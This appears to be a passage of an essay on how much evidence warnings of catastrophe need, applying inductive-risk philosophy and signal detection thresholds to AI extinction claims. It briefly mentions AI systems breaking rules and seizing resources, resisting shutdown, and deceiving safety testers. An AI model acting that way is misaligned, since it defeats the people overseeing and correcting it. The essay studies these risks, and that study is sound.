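Thorstad wants better direct arguments for the disputed claims, but he doesn't say how good they would have to be. A middle standard would have to be stricter than "this could happen" without asking for a precedent. Here are five conditions it might include:

- The person warning sets out a mechanism in steps that others can check.
- Experts who would be glad to refute the claim have tried and failed.
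- The claim predicts something observable before the catastrophe, preferably something that rival views don't expect.
- People who reached the conclusion separately agree on it.
- The proposed remedy doesn't chiefly benefit the person warning.

The objection depends on qualifying claims being easy to invent, but meeting these conditions takes a lot of work. Thorstad could describe the time of Carol in a sentence, while the warning about mirror life took 38 scientists and a 299-page report.

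Suppose 5 of 1,000 doomsday claims are true, and that 60 percent of the true claims and 2 percent of the false ones meet the standard. About 23 claims would pass, 3 of them true. A claim would have a 0.5 percent chance of being true before the check and about a 13 percent chance if it passed. Nobody has measured the real pass rates, but a standard can let in several false warnings without letting in all of them.

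The table applies the conditions to four claims. The religious one is from William Miller, an American Baptist preacher who calculated from a verse in the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers later settled on 22 October 1844.

| Condition | Miller's apocalypse | Alien invasion within ten years | Collider black holes | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | An act of God, with no steps to check | Physically possible, but no sign that it has begun | Stated in detail | Stated, but the last steps are disputed |
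| Hostile expert review | No agreed way to test the reading of the verse | Almost nothing to review | Failed | Experts remain divided |
| Earlier predictions | None clear enough to test | An approaching ship or its signals, which nobody has detected | Missing white dwarfs, which astronomers can in fact see | Several confirmed, though sceptics expected many of them |
| Independent agreement | Other readers relied on the same verse | None worth counting | Very little among physicists | Wide, but partly among people who know and read one another |
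| Who gains from the remedy | Mostly nobody | Depends on what the person asks for | Mostly nobody | Some people who warn, and some who dismiss the warning |

Miller's prediction was easy to falsify, since people only had to wait until 23 October. But it fails the middle standard because before then people could check only his arithmetic and his reading of the Bible.

The alien invasion does better on mechanism, because no known law of physics forbids travel between stars. It does badly on earlier predictions. A 1,000-tonne ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light has kinetic energy equal to about 100,000 megatons of TNT, and it would have to shed nearly all of it to stop here, perhaps visibly. If astronomers saw something like Alexander's hundred-mile-long starship slowing down, the same warning could meet most of the conditions within days. The standard therefore allows evidence to make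 a warning about aliens more credible and doesn't exclude it just for sounding silly.

Hostile review by physicists counted against the collider fear. Before they finished it in 2008, the fear would have looked better on this table, because it had a definite mechanism and no complete answer. That was a good reason to study the danger, though not necessarily to cancel the collider. People who say that a claim "passes" should say whether they mean it justifies an inquiry or a ban. An inquiry requires less evidence, although experts can't examine everything.

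The AI takeover claim fares much better than the claims of apocalypse and alien invasion, and better than the collider fear as it stands today. AI systems have already broken rules and seized resources for trivial goals, roughly as Omohundro predicted, whereas no alien activity has been observed. But the claim doesn't fully pass, because nobody has a trusted way to infer from such behaviour that humans will lose control. It has also survived expert review in a weaker sense than a proven result would, since many able experts reject it and many others accept it.

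### Where people still have to judge

The condition about remedies does not settle any of the four claims, though it works well against the mugger. Miller gained little by asking people to repent, so a sincere warning can easily be false. An honest person may also need money to prevent a real disaster. If 60 percent of people giving true warnings and 90 percent of those giving false ones ask for something that benefits them, the request has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which is only weak evidence that a warning is false. In the AI dispute, campaigners need donations, and large companies may like rules that burden smaller rivals. On the other side, Barnett and colleagues own a company that would suffer if people took the warning seriously.

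It is hard to tell from a list of names whether people reached the same view independently. Several of Miller's contemporaries reached dates near his, but they used the same few verses, so their agreement mainly showed that they read those verses alike. Many specialists in the 2022 tournament had links to effective altruism, and some probably met the argument for AI catastrophe through the same books and friends. Shared sources don't make the argument wrong, but they do mean that a hundred signatures may represent far fewer than a hundred separate judgements.

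People also have to decide who counts as an expert. A theologian knows more about the Book of Daniel than a physicist, and may say that only theologians should review Miller's claims. Requiring reviewers from outside the group that shares the belief would help with Miller, but it would also admit AI sceptics who know little about the technology. Anyone who writes such a list of conditions already has views about the cases, so someone who takes AI risk seriously may choose conditions that AI warnings can meet.

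*The Population Bomb* (1968) is a harder case than the four in the table. In it, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He had a mechanism, since populations were growing quickly and farmland was limited. Other scientists shared his fears, and his remedy didn't mainly benefit him. A fair-minded reader in 1968 might well have taken this warning seriously. Famines killed many people in the 1970s, but far fewer than Ehrlich expected, because farmers grew much more food. Since he had given a date, the same reader could see by 1980 that the prediction had failed and stop relying on it.

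## Whether high stakes should change how much evidence is required

In 1968, a reader of Ehrlich's warning could have thought mass starvation 10 percent likely and still wanted governments to store more grain. *Belief* here means how probable a person thinks a claim is. *Acceptance* means treating the claim as settled enough to assert, or to reason from without mentioning the doubt. *Action* requires neither a high probability nor acceptance. A family that buys fire insurance acts on the possibility of a fire without accepting that there will be one.

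People who say that a possible extinction calls for a lower standard of evidence may mean the standard for any of these. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether high stakes should change the standard for accepting a hypothesis. They use the term *inductive risk* for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis when the evidence is incomplete.

### Drugs and belt buckles

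The classic argument comes from Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
4. So scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses.

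Rudner wanted to show that values are part of scientific reasoning itself, so that even a perfect scientist would need them. Nobody disputed that scientists use values when they choose what to study, or that they have prejudices like everyone else.

He compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If tests made each claim 99 percent probable (an invented figure), a factory manager could ship the buckles but should hold back the drug.

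The manager can hold back the drug without claiming that it is poisonous, which is only 1 percent likely on her evidence. Evidence can be too weak to justify accepting either a claim or its opposite. Likewise, a person can refuse to accept that advanced AI is safe without accepting that it will kill everyone, because requiring strong evidence of safety doesn't provide evidence of catastrophe.

Rudner wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists had required it to be that the first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the question in those terms at all. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the expected loss at that limit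 was about 7,000 lives.

Compton also reportedly said that the calculated risk was slightly below his limit. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calls that estimate unjustifiable and contrasts it with the later safety studies for the Brookhaven collider, which gave only upper bounds on the risk. Physicists derive such a bound from something people would expect to have seen if the risk were higher. If the bound is one in a million, the true risk may be zero, but somebody still has to decide whether a risk of at most one in a million is low enough.

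### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects Rudner's first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He thinks they should only say how probable hypotheses are.

Suppose that tests on a sample of polio vaccine make it 99.5 percent probable (again invented) that the whole batch is free of active virus. That may be enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. If a scientist accepts the claim, she misleads the doctor, and if she rejects it, she misleads the vet. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for anyone with less at stake. She could serve both by reporting the probability instead.

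Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is 99.5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 99.5 percent, so she must make the same kind of value judgment about that hypothesis. Jeffrey answers that accepting that hypothesis is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other, though he considers the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admits that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation.

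Jeffrey is right that a person can be 70 percent sure of rain without concluding that 70 is the correct figure. But a scientist who publishes a figure must decide when to stop checking it and how to express it. The format alone can make an enormous difference, as it did when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds instead of percentages.

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, adds that scientists make such choices before they calculate anything. In a study completed in 1978, toxicologists exposed rats to three different doses of dioxin for two years and looked for tumours in slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Classifying doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while classifying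 them as healthy makes it look safer and may lead to people getting cancer. Douglas thinks pathologists should consider which error is worse. AI researchers make similar choices, such as whether to count a model that misread a shutdown notice as having resisted it.

The pathologist could also record the doubtful slides as doubtful. The philosopher Gregor Betz proposed something close to this in 2013, arguing that scientists can avoid contested value judgments by hedging each claim until what is left is beyond reasonable doubt. The pathologist would write that between 11 and 20 of the 50 rats had cancer, depending on how the unclear cases are classified, instead of reporting 18. Betz's reason was partly political. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, quotes his worry that findings "soaked with moral assumptions" would put personal autonomy at risk. People who rely on a scientist's results can't apply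 their own idea of a tolerable risk if she has already built hers into them.

Betz's critics often point out that "beyond reasonable doubt" is also a threshold. But people with very different values would usually all accept a claim that certain, so it hardly matters whose values determine the threshold. The bigger problem with hedging is that it loses information. Hardly anyone doubts that AI could conceivably cause human extinction, but that claim doesn't distinguish a 0.1 percent chance from a 20 percent chance.

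### What values may and may not do

Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, explains Douglas's distinction between two roles for values. Values play a *direct role* if someone believes a claim because the world would be better if it were true. They play an *indirect role* if they only affect how much evidence is enough. Douglas permits only the indirect role when scientists decide what to believe.

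Magnus adds that how bad something is differs from how bad it is to believe it. It is bad to have cancer, but someone who has it is usually better off believing so, because then she can get treatment. Applied to extinction, this means that the evidence required to accept a warning should depend on how much people would lose by ignoring a true one, not on how horrible the event would be. If nothing could prevent the catastrophe, they would lose little by ignoring the warning, however many lives were at stake. Anyone who cites eight billion lives as a reason to accept weaker evidence therefore also has to claim that a timely response could save a good share of them.

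Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, doubt that Douglas's distinction can be maintained. They argue that letting social values help determine whether evidence is sufficient also lets in wishful thinking. This could happen with AI. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. An enthusiast who won't call any risk below 50 percent serious says there is no serious risk, while a worrier whose threshold is 1 percent says there is one. Both can say they used their values only to set the threshold, even though each has reached the conclusion they started with.

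Uygun Tunç and Tunç also describe researchers who test whether a drug raises women's risk of breast cancer. Because these researchers think missing a real danger is worse than reporting a false one, they loosen their *significance level*, the rate at which the test flags harmless drugs as harmful by chance, from 5 to 9 percent. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 drugs are harmful and that the looser level raises the share of harmful drugs detected from 80 to 87 percent.

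| Significance level | Harmful drugs flagged | Harmless drugs flagged | Flagged drugs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 9% | 87 | 81 | 52% |

With the looser level, researchers correctly flag 7 more harmful drugs and wrongly flag 36 more harmless ones. A regulator might accept that trade, but a report that a drug "increases the risk of breast cancer" is now weaker evidence that it does, and a doctor who reads it may not know that the standard has changed. Uygun Tunç and Tunç want researchers to keep a shared standard to avoid this problem and to let others compare and combine their results. Researchers could keep that standard and still publish results that fall short of it, and the regulator could then act on those results.

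Dressel takes a position in between. He argues that an ideal scientist is never forced to use ethical values in a way that refutes the ideal of value-free science, but that she sometimes should use them. She should do so only when there is real uncertainty, she can't avoid the choice, and the consequences matter outside science. He thinks suitable safeguards can prevent scientists from thinking wishfully or imposing their values on others. A researcher who studies AI can often avoid the choice by saying she doesn't know yet, but governments have less room to do so.

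### One sentence and three speakers

In the sentence "advanced AI poses a serious risk of extinction", the words "serious" and "advanced" involve value judgments before anyone looks at the evidence. A 1 percent chance is serious when the danger is extinction, though it would be trivial for a minor harm. "Advanced" needs a definition, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adapts the argument from inductive risk to definitions of artificial general intelligence. It argues that social and political values should influence such definitions because they can have large social effects. But a new definition can make the sentence true only by changing what it is about. If "advanced" means "able to overpower humanity", the sentence is easier to defend but less informative about the next model a company will release.

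None of the philosophers was writing about this sentence, so the table extends their views to a case they didn't discuss.

| View | A scientist | An assessment panel | A government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of error sets the standard | May assert the sentence once the evidence is strong enough for the stakes, and should say which error she most wants to avoid | May assert it on the same terms, after discussing which errors are worse | May assert it on the same terms |
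| Scientists report only probabilities | Gives her probability and doesn't endorse the sentence | Gives its members' probabilities | Decides whether they are high enough to act on |
| Scientists hedge until no reasonable doubt remains | Says that nobody has ruled extinction out, and which assumptions would lead to it | Says only what nearly all informed people would grant | May call the risk serious as a political judgment |
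| Scientists keep their field's shared standard | Asserts the sentence only if it meets that standard | Does the same | May act on weaker evidence, without claiming that science has established the risk |

For an individual scientist, Jeffrey's advice seems the best of these. A scientist who says "I put it at about 3 percent, mostly on the basis of judgment" gives people more information than one who says "the risk is serious", and lets them decide for themselves whether that is serious.

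A panel will find that advice harder to follow. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. The UN's climate panel, for instance, uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66 percent, so if its authors are between 60 and 70 percent sure of something, they have to decide whether to use the word. A panel on AI hides how much its members disagree if it averages their estimates, and has to decide whose estimates to include if it gives the full range. But the panel can at least publish the numbers separately from its opinion of what counts as serious, so that readers can accept the numbers and reject the opinion.

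A government that waits is still making a decision, because waiting leaves the present rules in place. It can act without claiming more than the evidence supports. For example, it could say "we don't know whether AI threatens human survival, and we will require companies to test for it". Casper and colleagues think the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks. They note that calls for evidence-based policy served to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. Those precedents are a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more evidence, though such a demand can be reasonable even when a company makes it.

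### Low bars and high bars

High stakes can change what people should do without changing the probability of the danger. A household should get out of bed for a smoke alarm, for example, even if the alarm is probably false. Jeffrey finds the same reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry without being sure that it can produce knowledge. Jeffrey calculates that if knowledge is valuable enough, inquiry can be rational even when its chance of success is 1 in 1,000.

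High stakes can also increase how much evidence is required. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) considers two patients, one with a 75 percent chance of terminal cancer and the other with a 75 percent chance of flu. On one view of justified belief, the cancer diagnosis could require more tests, or more reliable ones, than the flu diagnosis. Yet a doctor would order a scan for cancer at a probability far below 75 percent. Because the disease is so serious, the doctor needs less evidence to order tests but more evidence to tell the patient that she is dying. Similarly, the possibility of extinction is a reason to investigate AI on slight evidence, but also to be cautious about announcing that everyone will die.

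### Price's case against *Nature*

Price comes closest to applying Rudner's argument directly to AI. He criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The editorial called stories of existential risk fearmongering and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. Price replies with the slogan "Big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He says he isn't taking a side on how dangerous AI is, but argues that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty that the stakes required.

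He recalls the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, when Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. One NASA official said he was appalled by their recommendation, and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. In Rudner's terms, the managers should have required strong evidence that the seals would hold, but in effect they required the engineers to provide strong evidence that the seals would fail.

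This is a strong argument against dismissing the risk, but it doesn't settle whether to respond with an inquiry or a ban. Price says little about the harm a false alarm would do. *Nature*'s complaint was partly that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms. Price answers that people can attend to both, though he grants that time and money are limited.

Price's one numerical suggestion is to use commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He doesn't say what would correspond to a flight. If it is a year of AI development, even the median sceptic in the 2023 search for cruxes, who gave a 0.12 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, implied an annual risk about 150 times that bound. In that case, either almost everyone, including most sceptics, should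 be alarmed, or people should tolerate more risk than Price suggests because AI also brings benefits.

Work that directly applies the argument from inductive risk to AI extinction is still hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026, though a few papers use similar reasoning. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) calls for stricter evidence for safety claims as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse, which is the same rule Rudner applied to the drug. Navaie cites aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, since nobody has the data to set such a figure for AI. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim.

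*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) weighs extinction, which would be the worst possible harm, against the chance that stopping AI development might delay a cure for cancer by many years. It therefore calls for a highly detailed justification from anyone who claims to understand these systems well enough to decide. That is sensible, but it gives a government no guidance on what to do while people are still working on the justification. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades how plausible a danger is by the quality of the evidence and whether it points for or against the danger, regardless of how terrible the danger would be. Weak evidence is a reason to look for more, through independent risk assessments and incident reports.

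### Fear and hope

Defenders of a low bar for evidence sometimes move from "this would be terrible" to "this is likely", which is the same mistake as wishful thinking but driven by fear instead of hope. Jeffrey describes a decision rule that matches each mistake. Under the fearful rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which amounts to assuming that they live in the worst of all possible worlds. Following the opposite rule amounts to assuming the best. He objects that anyone using either rule must suppose that nature is very sensitive to what people like and dislike. He allows that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but says that nobody had explained when.

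People can check whether the stakes are distorting a probability estimate by imagining different stakes and seeing whether the estimate changes. The world's population doubled from 4 to 8 billion between 1974 and 2022, so an asteroid could kill twice as many people, but it was no more likely to hit. Someone who would think an AI catastrophe more likely on learning that more lives were at stake is treating fear as evidence.

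Hope and fear can still decide what people investigate. Magnus describes Barry Marshall, a doctor who suspected in the early 1980s that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. Marshall's research funding was running out and he needed a breakthrough, so he had more reason than his colleagues to pursue the idea. He drank a vial of the bacteria and fell ill. His hopes led him to run the experiment, but the evidence came from his illness and the biopsies.

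Fear may also affect how people read a reassuring result. Navaie writes that passing a safety test may itself be evidence that an AI is deceiving its testers. This can be true but misleading, because the same pass can also make it more likely that the AI is safe. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, a 30 percent chance of being openly faulty and a 20 percent chance of being deceptive. Safe and deceptive AIs pass the test 95 percent of the time, and openly faulty ones 20 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance of deception rises from 20 to 26 percent, because the pass makes an open fault much less likely. But the chance that the AI is safe also rises, from 50 to 66 percent. A frightened reader who notices only the first change will be more worried, although the total chance that something is wrong has fallen from 50 to 34 percent.

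## Setting the threshold when a miss costs more than a false alarm

Someone who keeps hope and fear out of a probability estimate still has to decide whether the probability is high enough to act on. In the 1950s engineers and psychologists developed *signal detection theory* to analyse such decisions, including a radar operator's choice to report a faint blip as an aircraft. Any operator will sometimes report a flock of birds or ignore a bomber. How readily the operator should report a blip depends on how bad each mistake would be.

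Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true. *F* is the loss from a false alarm, meaning whatever people spend or give up by acting on the warning. *M* is the loss from a miss, meaning how much worse off people are if they ignore a true warning than if they act on it. Assume for now that acting averts the harm completely.

1. People who act expect to lose (1 − *p*)*F* on needless precautions.
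2. People who ignore the warning expect to lose *pM*.
3. Acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. We can also express it as the evidence someone needs:

likelihood ratio > (*F*/*M*) × odds against the warning before the evidence

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who initially gives the warning a 1 percent chance of being true has odds of 99 to 1 against it, so she needs a likelihood ratio (the probability of the evidence if the warning is true, divided by its probability if the warning is false) of 99/1,000, or about 0.1. She should act even if the evidence is nearly ten times as probable when the warning is false. Someone who starts at one in a million needs a ratio of about 1,000.

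The high stakes make the evidence each person needs a thousand times weaker than it would be if both mistakes were equally bad. But the second person still needs evidence about 10,000 times as strong as the first does, so the dispute about starting probabilities remains. She would act without any evidence only if someone convinced her that a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm. Pascal's mugger uses the same method, raising the stakes until the listener gives in.

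Sometimes the dispute makes no practical difference. In the 2023 search for cruxes, the median sceptic ended at 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant at 20 percent. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and acting would avert the harm, the threshold for acting would be about 0.1 percent, so both should act. The sceptic is only just above that threshold, however, and should not act if the precaution were slightly more expensive.

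### Partial protection and limited money

Few precautions remove a danger completely. If acting only halves the risk, people pay the full cost for half the protection, and the threshold doubles to about 0.2 percent. In general, if acting removes a share *r* of the risk,

*p* > *F* / (*r* × (*F* + *M*))

At 0.12 percent, the median sceptic should now decline.

The *p* in this formula is the probability of harm if nobody takes the precaution. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that people who estimate AI risk don't make clear which precautions they assume. Astronomers who were certain they could deflect a large asteroid heading for Earth might put the chance of extinction near zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. The commenter added that AI has no natural "no precautions" case, because companies try to make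 their systems controllable in order to sell them. A sceptic's estimate may therefore be low partly because she expects other people to do safety work.

Governments also have limited money and attention. If 200 warnings exceed the 0.1 percent threshold and would all cost the same to act on, but a government can afford to act on only 20, it should choose the 20 most probable. If the twentieth has a probability of 2 percent, the threshold in practice is 2 percent. The table shows how much evidence two people would then need, with *M* equal to 1,000*F* throughout.

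| Situation | Threshold | Ratio needed from 1% | Ratio needed from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting averts all the harm | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Acting halves the risk | 0.2% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| Acting averts all the harm, but there is money for only 20 of 200 warnings | 2% | 2 | 20,000 |

If some warnings cost more to act on than others, the government should rank them by how much expected harm each dollar averts. Caution protects people less well if resources are scarce, if it displaces other useful work, or if removing one hazard creates another. The National Academies discuss similar limits when covering Talbot Page's work on balancing the costs of misses and false alarms in chemical regulation.

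### Moving the threshold or improving the test

The kitchen smoke detector's sensitive setting caught 95 percent of fires instead of 60 percent. Over 10,000 nights with about one fire, it prevents 0.35 more misses on average but adds 90 false alarms. It is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 257 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Changing a detector's setting reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A new detector that also senses heat might catch 95 percent of fires with no more false alarms than the old one gives at its less sensitive setting. The household should prefer the new detector to the old one at either setting, however much harm a fire would do.

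Tornado forecasters in the United States have improved their test and moved their threshold. After they installed Doppler radar in the 1990s, the share of tornadoes they warned about rose from 35 to 60 percent, while the share of warnings that proved false fell slightly. Since 2012 they have put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that both false alarms and the share of tornadoes warned about have fallen since then, as we would expect from a higher threshold.

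Relaxing the credibility tests for one-shot risks would lower the threshold, so more warnings would pass, both true and false. Checking a warning's mechanism, or asking hostile experts to attack it, could make the tests better at telling true warnings from false ones.

To see how much a better test might be worth, suppose that 10 of the government's 200 warnings are true and that it can't tell which. The government has $2 billion, and acting on a warning costs $100 million, so it can act on 20. If it picks those at random, it will catch one true warning on average. Suppose instead that it can first study each warning for $1 million, and that the studies flag 80 percent of the true warnings and 5 percent of the false ones. Studying all 200 costs $200 million and flags about 8 true warnings and 9 or 10 false ones. The remaining $1.8 billion pays for 18 responses, which is enough on average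 to act on every flagged warning, so the government catches about 8 true warnings instead of 1.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often a study of an unprecedented risk would reach the wrong answer. But even a mediocre study can be worth funding when it costs a hundredth as much as a full response.

### What a false alarm costs

The household with the smoke detector loses two minutes of sleep to a false alarm, but a government that restricts AI on a false warning gives up whatever the restricted systems would have done, such as speeding up medical research. One of the false alarms that Hansen and Tickner examined shows how hard it is to measure such a loss. After animal studies in the 1960s raised concerns about irradiated food, US regulators approved no new uses of irradiation for nearly twenty years. Later reviews found the food safe for consumers. The US Department of Agriculture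 estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. But better hygiene could have prevented some of the same food poisoning, so the loss was smaller than the full benefit of irradiation. The loss from restricting AI likewise depends on whether people can get the same benefits in other ways.

Restrictions can also concentrate power, because a large company can afford an expensive licence more easily than a small one. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people who would have used those models bear most of the burden, while any protection goes to everyone.

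A worldwide ban would need an authority to find and stop anyone who broke it, and that authority might abuse its power. Suppose a ban had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction. Then no AI risk below 1 in 1,000 could justify the ban, even if the ban were certain to work and did no other harm. So *F* can also include a small chance of a one-shot catastrophe, and counting irreversible harm only in *M* would make *F* too low.

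Analysts can also count the harm of a miss twice, once in the threshold and again in the risk estimate. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Chemical Risk Assessment and Benefit-Cost Analysis Compatible?* warns that even one built-in safety factor can turn a regulation that would have reduced risk into one that increases it. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk by multiplying three quantities, and the true risk is 0.05 percent. If she doubles each quantity to be safe, she reports 0.4 percent. A government that acts on risks above 0.1 percent will then act when it shouldn't. It had already set its threshold low because a miss does more harm than a false alarm, so she should have reported her best estimate.

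### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

A false alarm might cause a later miss if people lose trust in warnings. Researchers have studied this effect most closely with tornadoes, because about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). After controlling for factors such as tornado strength and warning time, they estimated that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They also estimated that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse. If that is right, the threshold was already about where it should have been, and only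 better forecasts would help.

The strength of this research is that it measures deaths instead of what people say they would do. But it has no data on who heard a warning and ignored it. Tornadoes may also be harder to predict in some places for the same reasons that they are deadlier there.

Later research, which Lim and colleagues review, gave mixed results. In a study published in 2015, Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But people's beliefs about how often false alarms happened didn't match their county's record, so it is unclear how the record could have changed their behaviour. LeClerc and Joslyn found that reducing false alarms had no significant effect on whether people followed winter weather warnings. Ripberger and colleagues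 found that trust in the weather service fell after both false alarms and missed tornadoes. Forecasters who raise their threshold to protect their reputation may therefore damage it by missing more tornadoes.

Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States in 2016 and compared their answers with five years of county tornado-warning records. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to take it. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of their behavior. It also compared high false-alarm ratios with very high ones, so it can't show how people would respond if most warnings were right. In the average participant's county, about 87 percent of warnings were false, and about 30 percent of participants lived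 in counties where no observed tornado had followed any of the warnings.

These studies give some reason to doubt that a few false alarms about AI would destroy public trust. But people know that tornadoes are real, and they can respond to a warning by spending a short time in a safe room. A campaigner who asks a government to halt an industry for years is asking for much more, against a danger nobody has seen, so she could lose more trust after a false alarm.

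### When a government acts on a false alarm

The 1976 swine flu campaign in the United States, which Hansen and Tickner also accepted as a false alarm, shows why it is hard to judge a threshold from one outcome. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One soldier died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

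The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had been sure to prevent a similar pandemic, Ford's threshold would have been between 135/7,000 and 135/3,900, or about 2 to 3.5 percent. His advisers knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic, so they could reasonably think a pandemic was more likely than that.

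The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign after about 40 million vaccinations because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases, six fatal. Lawsuits added roughly $100 million to the cost. With hindsight, the threshold calculated in dollars should have been about 3 to 6 percent, and a careful adviser might still have thought the risk was higher. Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision was obviously wrong.

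One adviser suggested a less drastic option, making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. This would have saved little on production, but it would have spared people the side effects when no pandemic came. Others rejected the idea because they thought the virus would spread before health workers could distribute the vaccine. In 1957, the flu had arrived earlier than expected, and only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the first big outbreaks.

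From this and the other cases, Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with misses. Their evidence can't establish this, because they searched for alleged false alarms but took the misses from a separate collection of examples chosen by others. Their definition of a false alarm, taken from Hansen and colleagues, also excludes rules that address a real but minor danger and cost more than the harm they prevent. Such rules may be the most common way for a government to set its threshold too low. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

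Hansen and Tickner also suggest that governments can correct over-regulation quickly. The swine flu case supports this, since the mistake was obvious within a year, but the saccharin case doesn't. The United States began requiring a cancer warning on products containing this sweetener in 1977, because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and didn't drop the requirement until 2000. A warning about AI could be even harder to withdraw, because a year without a catastrophe wouldn't show that the danger wasn't real.

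### Who has to justify a restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government should restrict AI just because a formula recommends it. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy: if reasonable people can reject a contested belief, a government shouldn't use it as grounds for restricting what they may do. A government must therefore be able to explain its probabilities to the people its restrictions would burden, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do that for extinction by AI.

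This is a strong reason to make advocates of a restriction explain their estimates. But people who live with the risk from AI haven't all agreed to it either, and they can reasonably reject a company's belief that its product is safe. Shrader-Frechette distinguishes pure science from science that affects people's welfare in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*. Avoiding false claims of harm seems more important than avoiding missed harms in pure science, but that preference is harder to defend when people's welfare depends on the answer.

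Assumptions about what normally happens can also affect the estimate itself. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that debates about AI usually assume humanity will survive and then look for ways it might not, whereas Cappelen and colleagues start from humanity's destruction and look for ways to escape it. Both methods should give the same probability. If someone's estimate changes a lot when she switches methods, she has probably overlooked some possibilities on one side.

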